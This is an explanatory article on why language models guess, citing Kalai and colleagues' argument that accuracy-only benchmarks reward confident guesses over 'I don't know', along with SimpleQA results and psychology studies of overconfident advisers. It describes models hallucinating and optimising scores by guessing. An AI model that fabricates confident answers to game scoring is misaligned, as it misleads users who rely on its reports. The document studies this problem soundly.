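# Whether AI users and markets reward confident answers over expressed uncertainty

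## Guessing, hedging and abstaining, and who rewards each

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use these chatbots to look things up, so they often ask for facts that a model cannot reliably supply. The model's output then depends partly on what its developer and the developer's customers have rewarded.

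Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A birthday can't be inferred from a person's name or career, so unless the training text contained the date, a model can only guess one of 365.

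A model that doesn't know a date can guess "30 September", hedge with "I think it's 30 September, but I'm not certain", or abstain with "I don't know." Between these, it can signal doubt by giving less detail ("sometime in autumn") or by asking a question back. It can also state a probability, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a chatbot would sound odd saying it was 1/365 certain of a date.

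Whether it is best to guess, hedge or abstain depends on who is judging. Many tests of language models use accuracy-only scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point if it guesses and no chance if it says "I don't know". Someone who wants to send a birthday card is probably better off with no date than with a wrong one. The stakes are much higher in an example from *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, in which a hospital needs a patient's date of birth to verify the correct treatment.

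### Hallucination, abstention and hedging

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Gibberish and spelling mistakes don't count because they aren't plausible. Fiction written on request doesn't count because the model doesn't present it as fact, and the same reasoning, less comfortably, excludes a wrong date that comes with a clear warning. Usage varies. Horokh and Rizzo count any false information that a model outputs, and Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative definition, a statement without grounding in the training data or the prompt.

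A model can avoid some hallucinations by using a better method, such as working in steps. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. A better method doesn't help when a model is asked for an unpublished birthday, and the model can avoid a false statement only by holding back.

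Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Models also decline for other reasons, such as when a request is dangerous, and *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the research, treats the two together. It groups the reasons for declining by whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident enough to give it, and whether answering would conflict with human values. Only the first two are relevant to guessing, because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon is not expressing doubt about its knowledge.

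Hedging means giving an answer with words or numbers that express doubt about it. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that a model should not answer directly, uses a second language model to sort the responses and instructs it to count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions. An incorrect date given with heavy hedging might therefore count as a wrong answer on one test and an abstention on another.

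Developers have their own preferences among these responses. OpenAI (2025) ranked them in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. From best to worst, the order was:

- a confident right answer
- a hedged right answer
- no answer
- a hedged wrong answer
- a confident wrong answer

In this ranking, therefore, expressing doubt makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer less bad. One of OpenAI's worked examples concerns MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. A model may have memorised the hash of a common word such as "hello", in which case OpenAI prefers the bare answer to one that opens with "If I remember correctly". For "gremlin", whose hash the model has not memorised, OpenAI wants it to recommend a proper tool for computing the hash. A made-up hash breaks the guideline even with "I believe" in front of it. By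 the same reasoning, "I think it's 30 September" is a poor response from a model with no more reason to pick that day than any other.

The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a confident error is than no answer, so it doesn't establish how sure a model should be before it answers. It also comes from the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since replaced. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a text reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026.

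### Confidence inside the model and confidence in its wording

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If only 70 and 50 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 15 points. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes it as the standard way to assess calibration.

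Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Kalai and colleagues borrow a weather comparison from the statistician A. P. Dawid: a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecast 30% every morning would be calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, a model that assigned each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 would be calibrated about birthdays even if it had no information about anyone's.

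Such a model could still output only "30 September", and the reader would not see the low probability it had calculated internally. Researchers therefore distinguish a model's internal confidence, which they estimate in several ways, from the confidence its wording conveys. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer when a question has a fixed set of answers. For free text, it uses semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Comparing the three dates for Kalai's birthday is an informal version of the second method. Their disagreement points to very low internal confidence, even though each was stated without any sign of doubt.

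*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a formula for the mismatch. Each sentence of a response gets two numbers between 0 and 1: its decisiveness, meaning how sure a human reader would take it to be, and the model's internal confidence in it. The score for the whole response is

score = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

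In a two-sentence response, the first sentence might state a person's birthday flatly (decisiveness 1.0) when the model's internal confidence is 0.1, and the second might name the person's university with "I think" (decisiveness 0.7) when its confidence is 0.8. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The score is 1 minus that average, or 0.5. Perfect agreement would score 1, and 0.5 is the baseline expected if wording and confidence were unrelated.

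This property is called faithful calibration, and it differs from ordinary calibration. A model that is 95% confident internally in a false belief, and states it firmly, is faithful even though it is wrong. Correcting the internal numbers also doesn't correct the wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* observes that the classical correction methods work only on numbers and have no mechanism for carrying the result back into language.

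The reader's confidence may differ from both. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) defines the "calibration gap" as the difference between how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy and how well readers' confidence tracks that accuracy. Readers' confidence matters because it affects reliance, which means acting on a model's answer. Writing the date in a diary is reliance, and it is overreliance if the date is wrong.

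Raters, users and most buyers see how an answer is worded and sometimes learn whether it was right. They do not see the model's internal confidence, so they cannot directly reward the model for reporting it honestly.

### How a preference for confidence could reach a model

Developers do not need to want overconfident models in order to produce them. Other people's preferences can reach a model by four routes.

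The most visible rewards come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and leaderboards, which rank models by the results. According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developers in effect optimise these scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. The scores also help them decide which finished model to deploy. A company that releases the higher-scoring of two candidate versions, and then advertises the score, gives its users whatever behaviour the benchmark rewards.

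Ratings given during training are another, more direct route, because they alter the model itself. In the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give an answer a higher score the more a rater would probably like it. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make the kinds of answer that score well more likely. If raters chose a bare date over "I don't know" slightly more often than not, the reward model would learn to score bare dates a little higher, and repeated adjustment could turn that slight preference into a habit that also appears on questions no rater ever saw. Raters who favoured admissions of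 ignorance would instil the opposite habit, and Horokh and Rizzo list reducing hallucinations, by expressing uncertainty among other means, as an important goal of this stage of training. Developers also use language models in place of human raters, and the preferences of those models can be passed on in the same way.

Users can put pressure on developers by staying or leaving. A developer has a commercial reason to make its chatbot admit ignorance less often if users leave because of those admissions, and more often if they leave because it misled them. This signal is slow and hard to interpret, because people who cancel a subscription may not explain why, and someone who got a wrong birthday from a chatbot may not find out for months.

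Finally, organisations buy models for their staff or build them into products. A hospital or a law firm can test a model on its own documents before signing a contract, record its mistakes, and switch to a competitor. It may also have to pay for those mistakes. But a buyer without the time or skill to run such a test may rely on a leaderboard, and then the benchmark's scoring rules influence this purchase too.

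These judges differ in whether they know the right answer. A benchmark comes with an answer key. A rater comparing two answers that give different birthdays for an obscure person may be unable to check either, and may judge them by how they sound. Users usually ask because they do not know the answer. An organisation can often check an answer, though perhaps only after acting on it.

### Three views of what is rewarded

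Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing largely because the main benchmarks score only accuracy. A second view is that the market encourages guessing, because customers prefer an adviser who sounds sure and would leave a chatbot that often admitted ignorance for one that did not. A third view is that the market discourages guessing, because buyers who suffer the consequences of errors will pay for a model whose answers they can rely on.

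These views can all be partly true, since a student with a free chatbot and a bank with a contract are different customers, but their practical consequences differ. If scoring is the main cause, the people who run benchmarks could remove much of the problem by changing the rules. If customers want confidence, new rules would produce models that score well but sell badly. If buyers pay for reliability, developers have a reason to reduce confident errors regardless of how leaderboards score them.

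The disagreement is over a few factual questions. The scoring argument depends on whether the leaderboards developers care about still treat an abstention as a failure or have begun to penalise wrong answers more heavily than abstentions. The training argument depends on whether human or automated raters mark down an otherwise equally good answer for expressing doubt.

The view that customers prefer confidence depends on readers mostly missing confident errors or not holding them against the product, while the view that buyers pay for reliability depends on somebody catching them. If a phrase like "I'm not certain" doesn't change what readers believe and do, hedging protects nobody, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay for it.

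A model that abstains more often will sometimes withhold correct answers too. Most buyers would probably accept losing one correct answer for every ten errors avoided, but many would not accept losing one for every error avoided.

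## The argument that accuracy-only scoring teaches models to guess

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, all then at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology set out the scoring argument in a preprint in September 2025. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The preprint is "entirely theoretical", as Vempala put it in a talk published that December, and the *Nature* version adds an experiment on four commercial models. Both versions attribute hallucination to early training, which leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, and then to accuracy-only scoring, which rewards the model for filling those gaps with guesses.

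The gaps come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. A model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur constantly, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the text never mentions Kalai's birthday, training would produce the same model whichever day he was born, so its output can't favour the right date. Kalai and colleagues build their proof on this point. The model produces a date anyway, because text about birthdays usually contains one. To estimate how common such gaps are, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates how much is missing from a sample using the share of facts that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has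 no errors and includes plenty of people saying "I don't know". Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the text repeats them often.

Hallucination isn't necessarily permanent, because developers keep training a model after pretraining, and it can learn to say when it doesn't know something. Vempala sees no reason in principle why this later training couldn't eliminate hallucinations. The second half of the argument is about why it hasn't.

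### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under accuracy-only scoring, a model with probability p of getting a question right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Answering therefore gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. For example, random guessing on 100 four-option questions earns 25 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining on all of them.

Kalai and colleagues prove that under accuracy-only scoring, at least one answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept. Their proof, which they call trivial, starts from the fact that the grader gives a point for at least one answer and zero for every abstention. Since the number of possible answers is finite, the test-taker must think at least one has some chance of being right. The result also applies to models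 that search the web, since a search is sometimes inconclusive.

The preprint describes two hypothetical models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and Model B is identical except that it guesses wherever A would abstain. B outscores A on accuracy-only tests and so ranks above it. A would do better on a new test of hallucination, but that would be one result against the hundreds of accuracy-based tests that OpenAI says reward guessing.

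The preprint contrasts guessing with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with a single dedicated test, because dropping the word barely affects scores on other tests, whereas a model that stops guessing scores lower on most of them.

### Error penalties and the confidence threshold

An obvious remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

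p − (1 − p) × L

The result is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

This is the confidence threshold. The table shows it for four penalties, along with the expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
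| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when the penalty is 3 and abstain when it is 9. (The preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would give a threshold of two-thirds.) *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models with penalties written into the prompt. The highest penalty was 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

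Exams for people have used the same arithmetic. *Paper close reading*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about the preprint, gives the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test, which deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer before 2016. That put the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance of getting a five-option question right by blind guessing. A student who could rule out even one option had a 25% chance and did better on average by guessing.

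A test can also create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the first one. Kalai and colleagues used the abstention reward in their experiment because they consider it easier to understand.

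The formula doesn't set the size of the penalty, L. The right value depends on the stakes, which differ between a birthday card and a hospital record, so developers would struggle to agree on one. If the penalty is kept secret, a model also can't adjust its confidence threshold to match. Answering whenever it is more than 50% sure is the right policy for a penalty of 1 but a reckless one for a penalty of 9.

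Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. In the preprint, the instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and list the points for a right answer, a mistake and "I don't know". Instructions for an ordinary accuracy test would instead tell the model to make its best guess. With open rubrics, a single model can do well whatever the penalty for mistakes by adjusting how often it abstains. The researchers would add these instructions to benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. Separate hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community", according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which they quote.

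### How ten benchmarks treated "I don't know"

To see how common accuracy-only scoring was, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several existing benchmarks. The others, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, rank models on their own questions. Together they use ten benchmarks, and nine give no credit for "I don't know":

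- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which are wholly or partly multiple-choice
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which set mathematics problems
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions
- SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer, so even the one exception may encourage guessing. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, so even a wrong guess can earn a point.

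*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same pattern in four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

The figure of nine out of ten somewhat overstates the problem, because abstaining isn't a sensible response to every task. An IFEval task might be to write a summary of more than 300 words without commas. A model that fails hasn't guessed at a fact, and "I don't know" would be an odd reply. The criticism holds for the factual and mathematical tests. Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error next to its accuracy score, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration error of zero.

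The survey is also a snapshot. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and newer rankings such as AA-Omniscience do penalise wrong answers.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular politician was vice president. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, first with the questions alone and then with an open rubric that told the models to make their best guess.

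| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini has the better net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at −4.8 against −56.2 for o4-mini. OpenAI's 2025 post uses somewhat different figures, taken from the company's GPT-5 documentation, in which o4-mini is right 24% of the time and wrong 75%, while GPT-5-mini is right 22% of the time and wrong 26%. By those figures, the models are only two percentage points apart in accuracy but 49 apart in errors.

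Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, or nearly ten new errors for every extra right answer. Under accuracy-only scoring, this is an improvement, large enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini.

### A consistency check on four models

The 2026 experiment tests whether a developer who judged models by their scores would want to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In the simple method Kalai and colleagues chose, a model answers the same question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and answers "I don't know" otherwise. For example, a model that invented three different birthdays for the same person would fail this check.

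They ran it in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four frontier models, the most capable their developers offered at about that time. The table shows the results on the plain questions. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point due to rounding.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
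|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for each right answer it removed. Many users would probably welcome that, but accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer competing on accuracy would have rejected the check.

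Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with open rubrics at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and every model scored higher with the check at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

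The result at zero penalty is less informative than the others because it does not test abstention. Abstaining cannot improve the score there, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points, which shows only that two attempts are slightly better than one. The consistency check also requires two answers and a judgement for each question, and the experiment did not account for the extra computation.

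The *Nature* version reports that the check also raised scores on the plain questions, which didn't state the scoring rule, when graders applied a penalty of 1 or more. Stating the rule matters more for the accuracy score. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the plain questions right and 46% when told to guess, so its lower score was partly due to its tendency to abstain. An accuracy test that stated its scoring rule wouldn't penalize the model for that tendency.

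### Objections and replies

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a newsletter review, says the preprint's central idea isn't new. This is true of error penalties. Researchers in selective prediction have long studied classifiers that can decline doubtful cases, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Writing the penalty into the prompt also had a precedent, which the preprint credits to Wu and colleagues (2025).

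In its post, OpenAI concedes the point but argues that adding a few uncertainty-aware tests on the side is not enough, because the widely used benchmarks have to change.

That is a fair answer, but the proposal then depends on the people who run benchmarks adopting it. They could always have penalised errors, and the SAT has since dropped its penalty. *Paper close reading* expresses some doubt that changing existing benchmarks works better than adding new ones, and asks for evidence. The preprint's best argument here is that open rubrics make agreement easier. If each question states a penalty, nobody has to settle on the correct one, since even an arbitrary threshold is fair when the test-taker knows it.

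A more damaging objection is that benchmark scores are not the reward that developers use in training. *Paper close reading* asks why, if training after pretraining aims to maximise benchmark scores, the leading closed models hallucinate less even as their scores climb. Its author put the question about Kalai's birthday to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and neither invented a date. DeepSeek's chatbot still invented one three times in a row, but said it didn't know when the prompt offered that option. The post also suggests a different cause, that raters and reward models that can't check a claim may reward a plausible falsehood regardless of how leaderboards score answers. The author had read only the preprint's abstract and introduction, and acknowledges that the rest may answer these questions.

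OpenAI's post acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but claims that they contribute indirectly, through the choices developers make based on scores. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* draws this distinction more carefully, separating benchmarks that serve as a training reward, benchmarks that developers use to choose between finished models, and later training aimed specifically at honesty. Changing the scoring rules affects which models developers choose. It affects training only where a benchmark is also used in training, and it does not repair the training for honesty.

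OpenAI's models show that the pressure to select for accuracy is not overwhelming. The company released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and presented its lower error rate as progress. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination has decreased substantially since the early models. During that time, most of the benchmarks they surveyed gave no credit for abstaining. This is consistent with their argument, since pressure to guess may slow progress without stopping it. But the importance of that pressure then depends on its size, which they don't measure.

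A model may hallucinate because it can't retrieve a fact or because training has rewarded it for answering instead of abstaining. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. The consistency check doesn't separate them either, because it compares scores for finished models. A direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess. Other researchers have tried training methods that reward calibration. Success with those methods would show that rewards can change how often models guess, but not how much of the existing guessing comes from leaderboards.

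One objection to open rubrics is that they test whether a model follows instructions about risk, while users rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave almost the same share of wrong answers when told to guess, 76.7% and 79.3%. With no instruction, the shares were 20.8% and 76.8%. An open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers almost completely hides this difference, which people asking a chatbot ordinary questions would notice.

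Models don't follow the stated rules very well, either. In the 2026 experiment, they abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but still answered far too often at the higher penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that models kept answering as the stated penalty grew and their average scores turned negative, especially on hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to abstain didn't help.

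How a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the penalty for errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises several studies of this effect. In one, an "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B, a small model, decline to answer most of the time. In another, adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions. A third found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. One of the studies also found models far more sensitive to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, although the two can be mathematically equivalent. Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance with both wordings, but only in a small side test. A good open-rubric score could therefore partly reflect lucky wording.

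They argue in defence that the ability to adjust is worth measuring. A good student knows both the material and when a guess is worthwhile, and a model that does well across several penalties has shown that its users can control how often it abstains. They add that a test without a stated rule could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, but scoring this would require someone to put numbers on very different harms.

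Neither version of the proposal deals properly with hedging. The scoring has only three categories (right, wrong and abstained), and "I would guess 30 September" doesn't clearly fit any of them. Kalai and colleagues call the categories deliberately simple and would like future tests to handle such phrases. OpenAI's post recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, but the formula gives none to a hedged answer.

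Open rubrics would at least let a developer build a chatbot that abstains by default and guesses on request without losing points for its caution on accuracy tests. But a chatbot that guesses by default and abstains on request could score just as well. With open rubrics alone, the choice between the two would depend on other pressures, including what customers want when they ask a question without saying whether they want a guess.

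## The argument that customers prefer a confident adviser

Wei Xing, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, thinks customers would choose the chatbot that guesses. In a September 2025 essay in The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow*, Xing accepts that Kalai and colleagues' scoring proposal could reduce hallucination but predicts that it would ruin the product. Xing argues that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to, say, 30% of questions, people who expect a confident answer to almost anything would soon abandon it.

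Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, had made a related point a few months earlier. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) paraphrases him as saying that chatbots could show how confident the model is in an answer, but that there is no real incentive to do so. It then quotes him directly: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Sanders also told Axios that people should be using AI twice as much.

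Xing and Sanders discuss different features. A date marked "60% sure" still gives the user an answer, but "I don't know" doesn't, so customers could tolerate confidence levels and still dislike abstention. Both writers also mention cost, which gives developers a reason to avoid measuring uncertainty even if customers have no preference.

The argument about customers has three premises:

- Users take confidence for knowledge, so a chatbot that sounds sure seems to be the better source.
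- Users leave a chatbot that often says "I don't know".
- Rival chatbots that guess gain those users.

Xing offers evidence only for the claim that users leave, and that evidence is an analogy. Xing works on an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City, whose display sometimes flags its readings as uncertain, for example in bad weather or during calibration. People engage with the display less at those times than when it shows confident readings, even if the confident readings later prove inaccurate. The essay gives no figures for this. Bad weather might itself change how many people look at the display, and people who look at it less often haven't necessarily switched to another one.

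There is also reason to doubt the 30% figure. Xing calls it a conservative estimate based on Kalai and colleagues' analysis, but that analysis concerns facts that are rare in the training text and gives little evidence of how often users ask for them. Many requests, such as rewriting an email, don't require recalling a fact. A chatbot could therefore leave more than half of SimpleQA unanswered, as GPT-5-mini did, yet say "I don't know" far less often in ordinary use.

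The other two premises are conjecture in Xing's essay. Xing assumes that users prefer confidence and cites no case of users switching from a cautious chatbot to a bolder one. But psychologists have tested similar claims about human advisers, and some of their results support Xing.

### Confidence taken for knowledge

The main evidence that people take confidence for knowledge comes from Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. They proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates and was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave extreme estimates and was overconfident.

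*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports that the two advisers assessed 24 stocks, always agreed on whether each would rise or fall, and were both right about 18 of them. The extreme adviser simply added 15 percentage points of confidence, so a 65% chance of a rise became 80%.

Two-thirds of the students in a study said they would rather hire the overconfident one of two financial advisers, according to Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also tended to think that this adviser was more knowledgeable and had made more correct predictions, although both advisers had made the same number.

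The students may have been less gullible than this suggests. When a stock rose, a forecast of 80% was closer to the truth than one of 65%, so the extreme adviser looked better on the 18 stocks that both advisers got right and worse on only six. Someone judging stock by stock could reasonably have preferred the extreme adviser without using confidence as a shortcut. Price and Stone acknowledged a version of this explanation, that the students found the extreme adviser's judgements easier to tell apart. The students also don't appear to have had money at stake in their choice.

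People differ in whether they take confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers saw high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain.

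Careful thinkers may not prefer a modest chatbot. One of Price and Stone's experiments suggested that people with a greater "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, were more likely to prefer the extreme adviser. The findings don't contradict each other, because enjoying thought and avoiding trick answers are different traits, but they make it hard to say which customers would prefer which chatbot.

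### What competition does to advisers

A preference for confidence matters more if advisers respond to it. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), participants playing advisers tried to sell their advice to other participants. In one experiment, the advisers competed for customers. In another, each adviser was paired with a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. In a third study, competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

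Moore had presented an experiment of this kind in 2009, which New Scientist reported at the time. Crossing Wall Street's blog post *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reprints the report. In the experiment, volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before choosing, they could see how confident each adviser was but not what weight the adviser had guessed.

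More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their attraction to confidence had a stronger effect. When buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice, answers no longer became more precise over time.

This is the best experimental support for the idea that rivals who guess would gain customers. It also suggests that the pressure to be precise comes from competition, since a lone adviser whose customers could refuse to buy did not become steadily more precise. The version with four advisers is closer to the chatbot market, where several companies offer chatbots that can answer the same question.

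The buyers paid before they saw the advice, though, so they had little besides stated confidence to judge it by. Someone choosing a chatbot can try several, often for free, and read whole answers before settling on one. Moore also pointed out that following the most confident adviser often makes sense, because people tend to give narrower estimates on subjects they know well.

### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

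Confidence can seriously damage an adviser's credibility once people discover an error. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with courtroom witnesses. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes both experiments.

In one experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a mistake, saying that a campus thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Readers found the confident witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when the prosecution witness was uncertain and made the mistake as when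 the witness was confident and made none.

The other experiment had 103 participants and two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. Participants first believed the confident witness, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, so participants were using it to judge how far to trust the witness's confidence in general.

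These studies were small, with only about 12 readers for each version of the transcript, but they show a reversal that the confidence heuristic alone doesn't predict. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explained the reversal in a 2008 paper by arguing that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match, and then judge by the match. By this account, a confident chatbot has an advantage only until its users find out how often it is wrong.

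Sah and colleagues tested how much a confident adviser's appeal depends on whether people find out if the advice was right. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of winning $100. Each participant got advice from one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds, and was either about 95% or about 30% confident. Participants learned the true weight after each estimate.

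On a five-point scale, they rated accurate advisers 0.33 points more credible if they were confident (4.00, compared with 3.67 for the unconfident ones), but inaccurate advisers 0.61 points less credible if they were confident (2.23, compared with 2.84). If these effects simply averaged out, sounding confident would raise the credibility of an adviser who was right more than about 65% of the time. That is only a rough guide, because no adviser in the experiment was right on some photographs and wrong on others during those five rounds.

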